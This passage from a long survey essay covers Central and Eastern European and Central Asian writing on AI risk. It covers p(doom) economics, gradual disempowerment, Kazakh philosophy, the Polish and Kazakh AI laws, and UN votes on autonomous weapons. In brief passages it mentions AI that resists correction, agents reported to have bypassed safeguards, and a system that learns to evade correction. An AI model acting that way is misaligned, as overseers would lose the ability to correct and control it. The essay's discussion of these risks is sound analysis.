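Vyshynskyi and Liashko feared dependence on machines but took little of their reasoning from alignment research. Jakub Growiec, an economist at SGH Warsaw School of Economics, accepts most of the field's premises, including orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and has calculated what they imply for spending on safety. In Prague, Jan Kulveit and his co-authors accept that humanity could permanently lose control of its future, but they think this could happen without any AI seizing control.

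### The price of extinction

In *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, Growiec (2024) calls existential risk a blind spot of research on long-run economic growth, where economists usually assume that humanity will survive. He expects transformative AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at every task essential to the economy, within one to four decades. He describes it as a filter, after which civilisation will either grow much faster or vanish.

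Growiec doesn't need longtermism to justify paying for prevention, because he thinks the danger is close enough to threaten people already alive. A 10% risk of extinction within the lifetimes of today's 8 billion people would mean

0.1 × 8 billion = 800 million deaths

in expectation, before anyone counts the unborn.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break such a figure into parts. Klaus Prettner is an economist in Vienna, and "p(doom)" is the usual slang for the probability of a catastrophe from AI, here human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their formula is

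p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the main decisions, and p₃ the chance that its goals are wrong from the start. The last term covers an AI that starts with good goals but, with probability p₄, resists correction when those goals later turn out to need it. Someone who gives every step an even chance gets

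0.125 + 0.0625 ≈ 19%.

Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the four numbers, so the formula organises guesses without making them more accurate.

To weigh the risk against faster growth, they add up the value of all future years:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × u(C(t)) × M(t) dt

For each year t, u(C) is the value people get from what they consume. The first factor discounts that value at a rate ρ, because people care less about later years. M(t) is the probability that humanity is still alive. Extinction sets M to zero from then on, so the model counts it as the loss of everything people would have enjoyed.

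The model assumes growth of 1.75% a year if people keep control and, in the main example, 30% if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. AI under human control might well produce growth somewhere in between. But that would make a takeover less tempting, so this objection strengthens the case for caution.

For a worked example, take a discount rate of 3% and let value rise with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling is worth the same. The tables in the paper imply that consumption starts at about 47,000 units. A safe future with 30% growth is then worth

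ln(47,000) ÷ 0.03 + 0.3 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 359 + 333 = 692.

A 10% chance of immediate extinction removes a tenth of this, or about 69. Giving up a share s of consumption every year costs −ln(1 − s) ÷ 0.03. The two losses are equal when

−ln(1 − s) = 69.2 × 0.03 ≈ 2.08, so s ≈ 87.5%.

A planner acting for everyone would therefore give up seven-eighths of all consumption, every year for ever, to remove the risk.

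That is the most the planner would pay for complete safety, which nobody can provide. By the same method, lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about 2% of consumption a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. Spending has grown since then but is still far below 2% of consumption. Their argument that the world underinvests is convincing if more spending would reduce the risk even slightly, but the model cannot show that it would.

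They prefer a version in which extra consumption adds less and less value and the total never passes a ceiling. There, the planner would accept transformative AI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. This figure depends heavily on the unit of consumption. The model measures consumption in multiples of the minimum a person needs to survive, and 47,000 looks like yearly American consumption per head in dollars, which would make the minimum one dollar a year. On that scale people already enjoy 99.5% of the value they could ever have, so growth can add almost nothing. With a minimum of $1,000 a year, the tolerable risk rises to about 9%. The spending figure changes less, falling from 87.5% to 75%.

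Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, suggest why people pay so little. Someone who may die can still provide for children, but extinction leaves nobody to provide for, so people who take it seriously become more impatient. With a 1% risk of extinction every year, there is only a

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60%

chance that anyone will be alive to enjoy a benefit fifty years away. The greater the threat, on this account, the weaker the incentive to invest in avoiding it. The reasoning is most persuasive about risks that the investment leaves in place. If spending removes the danger itself, more people live to enjoy the result, which is why the planner in the other model pays so much.

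### Losing power without a takeover

Growiec and Prettner mention that people might hand power to AI voluntarily, because firms that kept slow human decision-makers would lose to firms that did not. Kulveit, who works at Charles University in Prague, built a whole theory of catastrophe on this kind of pressure with co-authors based mostly in Britain and Canada. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue as follows:

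1. Economies, states and cultures at present give people a good deal of what they want.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI supplies the work and the thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
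5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one spreads to the others.
6. People could therefore end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, which is why companies have customers to please. States need taxpayers, soldiers and police, and police can refuse to shoot. Even a harmful ideology dies out without living believers, which limits how much harm it can do.

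Kulveit and colleagues compare the state of the future to "rentier" states, which live on oil revenue and can afford to ignore their citizens. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work, and everyone strikes for a month. It loses

0.8 ÷ 12 ≈ 6.7%

of a year's revenue. If AI companies later pay most of the taxes and only 10% comes from people's work, the same strike costs

0.1 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.8%.

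The citizens still have the right to strike, but the government has much less reason to care.

In this scenario, nobody needs to plan a seizure of power. People might even grow richer for a time while their influence shrank, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they could no longer afford land, energy or food because machines put these to more profitable use. Lem's regulator had one badly chosen target, but here people could lose their influence even if every system carried out its instructions. Aligning each AI would therefore not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the decline, for instance by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

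### Objections and replies

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI and sharing out the proceeds would not solve the problem, because people living on state payments would depend on the state's goodwill while the state no longer depended on their taxes. The state would gain power over them, and they would have less influence over it. Owning shares in AI companies would help only for as long as courts and governments protected the owners. If people lost their shares, they could not rebuild their savings by working, because nobody would want their labour.

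*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection, that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good outcome because people are often selfish and incompetent. It also asks why people could not deal with problems as they emerge. Both answers depend on whom the AI obeys. An AI aligned with a ministry may serve the ministry's interests against the public's, and people can correct this later only if they still have some influence. The objection does show that delegation alone is not the danger. Patients, for example, lose nothing by leaving decisions to a surgeon, because they can choose another one.

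Readers of Kulveit's follow-up post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, asked why modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to them. Another reader answered that those who do contribute care about relatives who cannot. That support would weaken if nobody's contribution mattered. A third reader wondered whether Americans find the argument harder to grasp than people from countries whose governments ignore them, citing Belarus, where mass protests failed to move Alexander Lukashenko. But the Belarusian state still needed workers and police, so the example also shows that being needed does not guarantee people much influence.

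Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked whether a peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. Aristocrats lost power during the industrial revolution, and few people now regret it. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, whose welfare plainly counts, and their own descendants could still work and vote. The comparison would support Barnett's suggestion only if AIs had lives that mattered morally and people kept a secure place among them.

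The fullest objection from the region to Kulveit and colleagues' scenario comes from Jedlička (2026), of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he argues that they treat society as passive, with one loss of influence leading to the next and almost no resistance. Jedlička expects people to resist, as the Luddites did when they smashed textile machinery in 1811–1812, and imagines conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals". He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to develop differently because their institutions differ. He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in social life that people cause by anticipating superhuman AI, whether or not it arrives.

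Jedlička is right that a forecast without politics is incomplete, but his examples partly support the theory he criticises. The Luddites lost, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 won some of the protection from AI they demanded, but they had leverage because the studios could not yet make films without them. Resistance seems most likely to work while employers and governments still need people, which is a reason to act early, though people may still not act in time.

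### Danger to society and to the person

Other Polish critics developed similar fears without drawing on alignment research. Andrzej Zybertowicz, a sociologist from Toruń who advised President Andrzej Duda, published *Samobójstwo Oświecenia?* ("The Suicide of the Enlightenment?") with several colleagues in 2015. They argued that neuroscience and new technologies were devastating the human world. Zybertowicz wants to slow technology down, and worries about its effects on trust, attention and social bonds long before any machine becomes superintelligent. He puts much of the blame on people who promote technology too enthusiastically. On Kulveit's account, replacing those people would change little, because competition would push their successors in the same direction.

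Catholic personalists start from the individual. Karol Wojtyła, the best-known Polish personalist and later Pope John Paul II, distinguished in *Person and Act* (1969) between what a person does and what merely happens in a person. He thought people form themselves through acts they choose, and that they need to act together with others. His distinction applies to a society in which machines provide everything, though he was not writing about AI. Its members would be comfortable, but most of what shaped their lives would happen to them. Kulveit and colleagues value human participation largely because it gives people leverage. For a personalist, as for Vyshynskyi, losing that participation would be bad even if the machines served people perfectly.

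Like the Ukrainian argument about judgement, this view needs to specify which acts matter, since leaving some tasks to machines, such as washing clothes, doesn't make anyone less of a person. But it explains what would be missing from a future that satisfied everyone's preferences, which Growiec and Prettner's sum of consumption does not measure.

Scholars in the Polish posthumanities question the personalists' idea of the human being. Much of their work concerns animals, plants and the remains of the dead more than computers. Ewa Domańska, a historian in Poznań, has argued for a posthumanist approach to the humanities. Joanna Zylinska, a Polish-born theorist in London who translated Lem's *Summa Technologiae* into English, has written directly about AI. In *AI Art* (2020), she, like Ferrando, treats humans as having always depended on technology, and she distrusts apocalyptic stories that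 cast engineers as saviours.

A posthumanist could fairly ask Kulveit which humans now have the power that humanity is about to lose, since many people have very little. Kulveit and colleagues say they are not claiming that existing institutions are just. Their argument depends only on the claim that things could get worse for nearly everyone. People and their tools have always depended on each other.

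### Poland's AI law

Poland's law applying the EU AI Act is in force as of December 2026. The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, passed the government's bill on 11 June, and President Karol Nawrocki signed it in July. Most of the law took effect on 11 August, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce* (2026). It sets up a Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence to supervise the market and a sandbox for companies. Citizens have had the right to complain about violations since October. Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026) reported that the commission would be able to start work in November. The commission will have less to enforce at first than the government planned, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

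The public case for the law had little to do with extinction or disempowerment. Interia Biznes' *Koniec z inwigilacją przez AI. Powstanie pierwsza w UE piaskownica regulacyjna* (2026) reported officials' promises to end surveillance by AI and control algorithms. When Nawrocki signed the law, he drew attention to security, according to Money.pl's *Jest podpis pod ustawą. Nawrocki zwrócił uwagę na bezpieczeństwo* (2026). This is compatible with Zybertowicz's fears, but it is poor evidence of his influence because most presidents talk about security. Growiec has tried to reach the public, including through Polish articles for the website Homo Digital, but his arguments played no visible part in the case for the law, and neither did those of Kulveit, the personalists or the posthumanists.

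The division of work within the EU probably explains much of this. The AI Act already sets the main duties, and the European Commission supervises the most powerful general-purpose models, which are the most relevant to a loss of control. Polish legislators mainly had to decide who would enforce the remaining rules and how. Poland could meet Growiec's demand for more public money for safety research through its budget, without changing this law.

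The right to complain comes closest to Kulveit's concerns, because it gives people a deliberate way to influence how others use AI on them. But people also have influence because the state needs their work and taxes, and the right to complain does not protect that. If Kulveit is right, complaints will have less effect as that need declines, even if the procedure stays the same.

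## Central Asian writing on AI, dependence and language

Philosophers in Kazakhstan have written about human extinction and loss of control, though no Central Asian scholar is known abroad for work on alignment as Growiec and Kulveit are. The literature is small, but at least two Kazakh papers discuss these dangers at some length. Neither paper is mainly about them, and both take most of their arguments from elsewhere.

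Uzbek, Kyrgyz and Tajik scholars may have written something similar in journals and conference volumes that international indexes miss. One volume, from the conference "Worldview Horizons of Artificial Intelligence Development", came out in Uzbekistan in May 2025. It includes a paper by Altaev and Tokhtakhunov, of Al-Farabi Kazakh National University in Almaty, on how AI affects social reality.

### Five scenarios in Kazakh

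Amangeldiyev and Abdibek (2023), who teach philosophy at the Eurasian National University in Astana, wrote *Жасанды интеллект мәселелері* ("Problems of Artificial Intelligence") in Kazakh. They take five scenarios from a Russian review of 2019:

1. A machine becomes conscious and turns on people, who can neither deceive it nor break it.
2. Machines do everything in people's place, which the review counts as the optimistic outcome.
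3. People build a machine to solve humanity's problems. It decides that people are the cause and sets about destroying them.
4. Machines take skilled jobs, such as trading in banks, as well as factory work.
5. Only programmers keep their jobs, until AI no longer needs them and they no longer know what is happening in its code.

The third scenario is closest to Bostrom's argument, which does not depend on AI being conscious or hostile. The review calls the fifth scenario fantastical, but programmers already hand much of their work to AI.

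Amangeldiyev and Abdibek cite the Russian translation of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but the passage they introduce as his view of the danger lists benefits, such as ending poverty and reversing ageing. They don't mention orthogonality or instrumental convergence. Their warnings of extinction come from a Russian review and a quotation from President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, who said that even Elon Musk wanted to pause AI because it might threaten all humanity.

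Their own conclusion is closer to Vyshynskyi's. They think people who trust machines to think for them are losing the ability to think, while machines are acquiring something like feelings. They accept that nobody can give up AI now and ask for deeper ethical reflection on where to use it, but don't say which uses such reflection might rule out.

### The singularity as an idea that guides people

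Dunaev, Dzamanbalayeva and Kurganskaya (2024), of Kazakhstan's state institute of philosophy, political science and religious studies, describe the singularity as an attractor in their Russian article *Технологическая сингулярность как аттрактор эволюции цифрового общества* ("Technological Singularity as an Attractor for the Evolution of Digital Society"). In the study of self-organising systems, an attractor is a state towards which many different paths lead, as a marble ends up at the bottom of a bowl wherever in the bowl it starts. The singularity is an unusual attractor because it does not exist yet, but Dunaev and colleagues argue that people's belief that it must come already shapes how they fit technology into nature and society.

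This suggests how a forecast could help bring about what it predicts. A company that thinks superhuman AI is inevitable has a reason to build it before its rivals do, and its investment makes the forecast more likely to come true. Jedlička's "social singularity" also comes from people's anticipation of AI, but he expects them to resist it.

Dunaev and colleagues deny that the singularity is inevitable and distrust extrapolations from past trends. But they also say that nobody can stop technological progress or find reliable ways to avoid its destructive effects. Both claims can be true only if progress could take another direction, and Dunaev and colleagues don't describe one. They therefore give little support for their advice to reject both technocrats' hopes of salvation and technophobes' prophecies of doom.

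Dunaev and colleagues draw on the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari to explain how people would lose control. An e-reader can record where its owner speeds up, slows down or stops reading, and with added sensors it could learn what makes that person laugh or get angry. In this account, people hand over rights to algorithms through everyday choices, without a government ordering it. Dunaev and colleagues add that people who let algorithms manage society for humane reasons would undermine humanism, because humanism depends on people making their own laws. Kulveit, by contrast, puts more weight on competition than on everyday choices.

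The part of the article most specific to Kazakhstan is about people with too little technology. A survey firm studied Kazakh society for the institute in 2022, after lockdowns had moved much of education and public life online. The article reports that people without devices, a connection or the skills to use them were losing opportunities and falling into poverty. One respondent said that pensioners trust only what television tells them. Another doubted that there was any inequality, saying that people simply had to learn. Someone can lack access to technology and still be subject to an algorithm's decisions, such as a pensioner who can't use the website on which an algorithm assesses her claim.

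### Surveillance and religion

Both papers quote foreign writers to warn of surveillance. Amangeldiyev and Abdibek quote the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who feared that computing would lead to control over everything, and that it would be too late to object once such a state was firmly established. Neither paper examines how Kazakhstan's own government watches its citizens.

Religion has an even smaller place in these writings, although most people in Central Asia are Muslim. Dunaev and colleagues complain that transhumanists leave spiritual purposes out of their plans to improve human beings. Yet they quote Harari's prediction that liberalism and free markets may go out of use like flint knives, tape recorders, Islam and communism without commenting on his inclusion of Islam. The fear for religious values that is prominent in Moscow is hard to find here.

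### Models for small languages

A language model learns less about a language that has little text online, and Kazakh has far less than Russian or English. Developers in the region usually start from a foreign model and train it further. KazLLM, which a research institute at Nazarbayev University in Astana released in December 2024, adapts Meta's Llama. *Saidzoda-Kazakh-EmbeddingGemma-300M* (2026) describes a much smaller project that adapts a Google model for searching documents. The developers generated questions in Kazakh about source passages and trained the model once on each pair of question and passage.

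They measured how often the passage it ranked first was the right one. Its score rose by 17.2 percentage points, though 33 of the 194 models with published results on the same test still did better. The training also improved its results in Uzbek and Kyrgyz. A similar model trained only on Tajik improved in those languages too. Tajik is related to Persian, not to Turkic languages like Uzbek and Kyrgyz, so some of the gain probably came from learning the task. Developers may therefore not need a large collection of text in each small language.

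Nobody abroad can switch off a downloaded model, but Kazakh developers who adapt one will still depend on foreign companies for newer models. Kazakhstan's government seems less concerned about this than Russia's, which wants sovereign models. Tokayev told a forum in Astana in 2026 that no country could fully realise AI's potential alone, according to the radio station Govorit Moskva.

Weak support for a language can also make a model less safe. Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *KZ-SafetyPrompts*, collected 5,717 requests in Kazakh on subjects such as self-harm, violence and radicalisation, many of them in the style of a child or teenager. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused 28.2% of them, which means that it responded in some other way to about

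0.718 × 5,717 ≈ 4,100.

Refusal rates ranged from 5.5% to 53.8% depending on the category. A low rate is not always bad, because a kind and careful reply to a teenager who mentions self-harm may be better than a refusal. The rate alone also does not show that the language caused the model to refuse less often. Testing this would require giving the model the same requests in English, which the dataset's translations make possible. If a model refused requests in English that it allowed in Kazakh, it would have an alignment failure that English tests could not reveal.

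### Kazakhstan's AI law

Tokayev created a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development in September 2025. Kazakhstan's law *On Artificial Intelligence* followed on 17 November and took effect on 18 January 2026 (Mammadov, 2026, *Kazakhstan adopts its first AI law*). Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, call it the first specialised AI law in the Eurasian Economic Union, which includes Russia. The ministry said it would attract international investment and strengthen the country's position as a regional leader, according to Asia IP.

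The law sorts AI systems in two ways, by risk and by autonomy.

| Level | Risk: what may happen if the system fails or stops | Autonomy: who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Very little effect on users | The system advises and a person decides |
| Medium | Less effective work, moral harm or material damage | The system decides, but a person can correct or cancel the decision |
| High | An emergency, or serious harm to defence, the economy or people's lives | The system decides, and nobody can correct or cancel the decision |

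Owners choose the risk level of their own systems. The levels depend on what happens when a system breaks down, so they suit software that runs a power grid. Alignment researchers worry more about a system that keeps working towards the wrong goal. Lem's economic regulator would probably count as high-risk, but only because the country would suffer if it stopped.

The highest level of autonomy is much closer to their concerns, since it covers machines that nobody can correct. The law leaves the rules for fully autonomous systems to other laws, although some press reports, including one by tech.az, said that it prohibits them. Another article of the law requires owners and users to keep continuous control of their systems, which is hard to reconcile with allowing a system whose decisions nobody can cancel. The levels also refer to what a system is designed for, so an agent designed to accept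 correction might stay at the medium level even after it had learned to evade correction.

The law bans seven kinds of AI system, including those that manipulate people into harmful decisions, exploit their age or disability, or use biometric data to classify people in order to discriminate against them. It also bans scoring people by their social behaviour and detecting their emotions without consent, except where other laws allow it. These exceptions could let the state use systems that companies are forbidden to use.

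The ban on manipulation applies to both Kazakh and foreign systems, and the law does not list values that a model must support. At least on paper, it therefore protects people's freedom to make up their own minds better than Russia's rules on values do.

### Labradors and empty fears

Tokayev has spoken about losing control of AI more often than one would guess from Kazakhstan's law. The newspaper Karavan reported that in July 2026 he said AI's capabilities were outpacing people's collective ability to understand, assess and regulate it. On 15 October he told an Asian security forum that AI must not outgrow humanity's power to control it. He also said that AI agents had already bypassed safeguards and entered outside systems without permission, according to Astana TV.

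Six weeks later he was in Moscow for the conference at which Putin called for Russian AI. He told young specialists there that AI "is not in principle a threat" and dismissed the idea as "empty fears". The Russian news agency Prime reported that he was discussing unemployment and cited a forecast that 170 million jobs would appear by 2030 and 90 million would vanish. He may have meant only that AI does not threaten employment. Even then, a net gain of 80 million jobs would not help people who lost their jobs and could not do the new ones.

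On 2 December, at an awards ceremony for businesses, he said that future generations faced the fate of pets in a single "matrix" run by a superintelligence, and credited Musk with comparing them to Labradors. The Russian outlet APN remarked that he had somehow concluded that Kazakhstan needed as much digitalisation as possible. More digitalisation might keep Kazakhs from depending on better-equipped countries, but it would not obviously protect them from a superintelligence that ruled everyone.

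### The region at the United Nations

Kazakhstan's neighbours also treat AI mainly as a means of development. Uzbekistan's strategy, adopted in October 2024 and running to 2030, aims to increase sales of AI products and the number of laboratories. Kyrgyzstan included a chapter on AI in its 2025 Digital Code and gives software companies tax breaks through its High-Technology Park.

Tajikistan's President Emomali Rahmon proposed a UN resolution on artificial intelligence in September 2024, and the General Assembly adopted it by consensus on 25 July 2025, according to the state news agency NIAT Khovar's *UN General Assembly Adopts Historic Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Initiated by Tajikistan* (2025). All five Central Asian states sponsored the draft, *Role of artificial intelligence in creating new opportunities for sustainable development* (UN General Assembly, 2025).

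The draft calls a lack of digital infrastructure, connectivity and skills "a fundamental challenge". It encourages richer countries to share training and technology, and supports wider access to open models, data and computing power. It excludes military uses. It repeatedly uses the words "safe, secure and trustworthy" but doesn't mention loss of control or extinction.

The draft also "notes" a plan for a regional AI centre in Dushanbe, the Tajik capital, but promises no money for it. The United States called the centre duplicative and declined to help pay for it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolutions on UN Cooperation with Parliaments*. A less expensive Tajik request succeeded in August 2026, when the Assembly proclaimed 31 August the International Day of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (International Diplomat's *Adoption by the United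 Nations General Assembly of the Resolution* (2026)). The date refers to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name.

### When missing out is the danger

The UN text presents slow adoption of AI in Central Asia as the danger, whereas many English-language writers on existential risk fear that AI is advancing too fast. Both views can be right, since a country may lose income by adopting AI late even if the companies building the most powerful models ought to slow down.

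Some invented numbers show why a small country might care mostly about the first danger. Suppose that staying out of AI would lower Kazakhstan's growth from 5% to 4% a year. After twenty years its economy would be

1 − (1.04 ÷ 1.05)²⁰ ≈ 17%

smaller than it could have been. Suppose also that AI carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and that Kazakhstan contributes a thousandth of that risk. By staying out, it would reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points. That would save about 2,000 of its 20 million people in expectation, but 800,000 people worldwide. Nearly all the benefit would go to foreigners, while Kazakhstan would bear the whole cost.

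A government that fully accepted Growiec's estimates could therefore still promote AI at home and ask the large powers to show restraint. Tokayev has done roughly this. According to Prime, he said on 1 October 2026 that regulation should take account of risks without obstructing development or investment. Karavan reported that he also suggested an agreement on superintelligence initiated by President Trump could become a global model.

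The philosophers don't have to attract investors, so their relative silence needs a different explanation. They don't examine the case for existential risk. Amangeldiyev and Abdibek repeat the warning without its main argument, and Dunaev and colleagues reject prophecies of doom in general without discussing how a capable machine with the wrong goal would behave. A small number of researchers would explain this better than a different judgement of the risk, since a philosopher who has to cover the whole subject in one article has little room for any single argument.

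Funding probably matters as well. The state paid for both papers, through one project on Kazakh society's digital transformation and another on the digital society as a condition of social justice. Such grants give philosophers much more reason to write about pensioners who can't get online than about a machine that resists being switched off.

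## Do these ideas explain what states say abroad?

Kazakhstan and Russia share seventy years of Soviet schooling, but in 2025 Kazakhstan sponsored a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons that Russia voted against. This difference needs explaining if inherited ideas about machines shape foreign policy.

If these ideas shape what states say abroad, states with the same intellectual tradition should take similar positions, and a state should keep its position when its interests change. Neither test is strict, because people can interpret the same tradition in different ways. But if states that share a tradition vote on opposite sides, the tradition is of little use for predicting their votes.

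### The votes on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further action by a person. The General Assembly has voted on a nonbinding, Austrian-led resolution about them every year since 2023. In the first, it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and in the second, it added talks in New York. In the third, it asked the parties to a weapons convention in Geneva to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

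Russia voted against all three. In 2023 it was one of five states that voted no, with Belarus, India, Mali and Niger, while 164 voted in favour, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. Support seems to have hardly changed since. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, gives a count of 163 for autumn 2026.

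The official roll call for 2024, in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), allows a rough test of the Soviet inheritance. The fifteen former Soviet republics split four ways:

- **For:** Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Moldova, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan
- **Against:** Russia and Belarus
- **Abstaining:** Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania
- **Not voting:** Azerbaijan and Turkmenistan

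Seven of the 15 former Soviet republics (47%) voted in favour, compared with 166 of all 193 UN members (86%). A Soviet past does seem to go with weaker support, but the war explains the pattern better than a shared education does. The two republics that voted against were Russia and its closest ally, and the four that abstained were Ukraine and three small states that border Russia. Poland and Romania, which were never Soviet republics, also abstained. The war doesn't explain every vote, since Finland has a longer border with Russia than any other EU country and voted in favour.

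Poland probably abstained because it prefers another route, which is to clarify how the existing law of war applies to these weapons. The record of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) lists Poland, with the United States and five other countries, as a co-author of draft articles on that subject. When the committee voted on separate paragraphs in 2025, Poland supported the one affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons and abstained on the one recalling the Assembly's earlier resolutions. Ukraine did not vote on the opening paragraphs. Its army depends on increasingly autonomous drones, so its government has good reason to avoid either defending or condemning them in public.

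### Other agreements

Three other texts help show where each state stands. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty that requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not cover national defence. The American-led declaration on military AI, from 2023, is voluntary. One of its provisions is that armed forces should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, issued a statement that put the UN at the centre of AI governance and stressed each state's right to make its own rules.

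| State | Weapons vote, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Council of Europe convention | US-led military declaration | BRICS statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | No | No | Yes |
| Ukraine | For or absent | Abstained | For or absent | Signed | Endorsed | No |
| Poland | For or absent | Abstained | Abstained | Through the EU | Endorsed | No |
| Kazakhstan | For or absent | For | Sponsor | No | No | No, but a BRICS partner |
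| Uzbekistan | For or absent | For | For or absent | No | No | No, but a BRICS partner |
| Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan | For or absent | For | For or absent | No | No | No |
| Turkmenistan | For or absent | Absent | For or absent | No | No | No |
| United States | For | For | Against | Signed | Led it | No |

"For or absent" means that a state was neither among the opponents nor among those abstaining. The 2023 column refers to the committee vote.

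Russia's absence from the Council of Europe convention is weak evidence about Russian ideas, because the Council expelled Russia in March 2022, before governments negotiated the text. The Dutch hosts of the first summit on military AI, in February 2023, also did not invite Russia. However, Russia chose not to endorse the American declaration, which was open to any state.

### Russia's case against new rules on weapons

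Russia's delegate, Belousov, explained his country's vote to the UN General Assembly committee in November 2023. His argument had four parts:

1. International law already applies fully to autonomous weapons and does not need updating for them.
2. Such weapons can do some tasks better than human operators and make fewer mistakes. They are useful for defence, against terrorists and against mines.
3. Considerations of humanity, public conscience and human rights cannot be the only grounds for restricting a type of weapon.
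4. The expert group in Geneva includes all the leading states and works by consensus, so moving the subject to the UN would be "counterproductive".

He concluded that there should be no binding agreement and no moratorium, though Russia would discuss in Geneva how to apply the existing law.

The first point is true, since an army that sends out a machine must still distinguish soldiers from civilians. But a commander can obey that rule only if he can predict what the machine will do. The Moscow academics Pomozova and Litvak (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition* that nobody can guarantee that AI systems will obey their commanders until researchers can explain how the systems reach their decisions. If they are right, commanders cannot be sure of complying with the existing law, even though it applies to these weapons.

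The second point may also hold for particular tasks, such as clearing mines. It supports rejecting a total ban, but not rejecting a rule that armies must first show that a weapon makes fewer mistakes than people do. Russia has been consistent on the third point. In 2025 it abstained on the paragraph in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirming that international law applies to these weapons, even though Belousov had said the same thing two years earlier. It probably abstained because the paragraph also mentions human rights law.

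The fourth point matters most in practice. The Geneva convention has 128 parties, and any one of them can block an agreement. Even if each party were 99% likely to accept a text, and decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept it is only

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28%.

In November 2026, seven countries proposed starting negotiations on rules. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and campaigners mostly blamed Russia, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

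Belousov's argument shows no obvious influence from the thinkers Russian officials might have cited, and it contradicts several of them. Nazaretyan held that restraint has to grow as weapons become more powerful. Kutyrev and the World Russian People's Council warned against letting machines decide for people, while Belousov considered removing the "human factor" an advantage.

The Soviet view that machines have no purposes of their own fits his argument better. If only people have purposes, then laws that bind people may be enough. But an Austrian diplomat could use the same premise to argue that a person must always make the decision to kill, since a machine cannot be held responsible for a death. The premise is compatible with both policies, so it cannot explain why Russia chose one of them.

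### Russia's call for world rules

On 1 October 2026 President Putin told the Valdai Club, an annual gathering of foreign-policy experts, that it would be very good to work out rules for AI in time and "in the interests of all humanity". RT reported that he also called digital totalitarianism inhumane and a dead end, and said that changes in the world were already affecting people's biological and moral nature. These remarks sound much more like the Russian philosophers than Belousov's did.

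Russia's proposal the next month was more modest. Its draft resolution, which a General Assembly committee approved in late November, supports the UN's new scientific panel on AI and its global dialogue on governance, according to the legal news agency RAPSI. The draft covers only non-military uses. Russia's call for rules in October is therefore consistent with its resistance to rules on weapons in Geneva in November, but only if the interests of "all humanity" do not include such rules.

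Russia also wanted different forums for the two subjects. It had told the Assembly to leave autonomous weapons to Geneva, but it brought civilian AI to the Assembly. A Russian diplomat could reasonably argue that every country has a stake in development, while talks on weapons need the states that make them, a point American diplomats had made themselves. But the choice also suits Russia's interests, because it can veto rules it dislikes in Geneva and can win a vote in the Assembly without Western support.

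It won this one narrowly. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the result as 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, so the share in favour was

79 ÷ 183 ≈ 43%.

Of the 177 states that voted on the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, 164 (about 93%) supported it. Belousov had complained that the first such resolution would divide the international community, but Russia's own text divided it far more.

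The objections to the Russian draft were partly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the EU and so for Poland, said the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before governments had discussed the substance. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Russia replied that it was not duplicating anything. Its deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the states in favour wanted a digital future without "dictate" by certain countries and corporations, Vesti reported.

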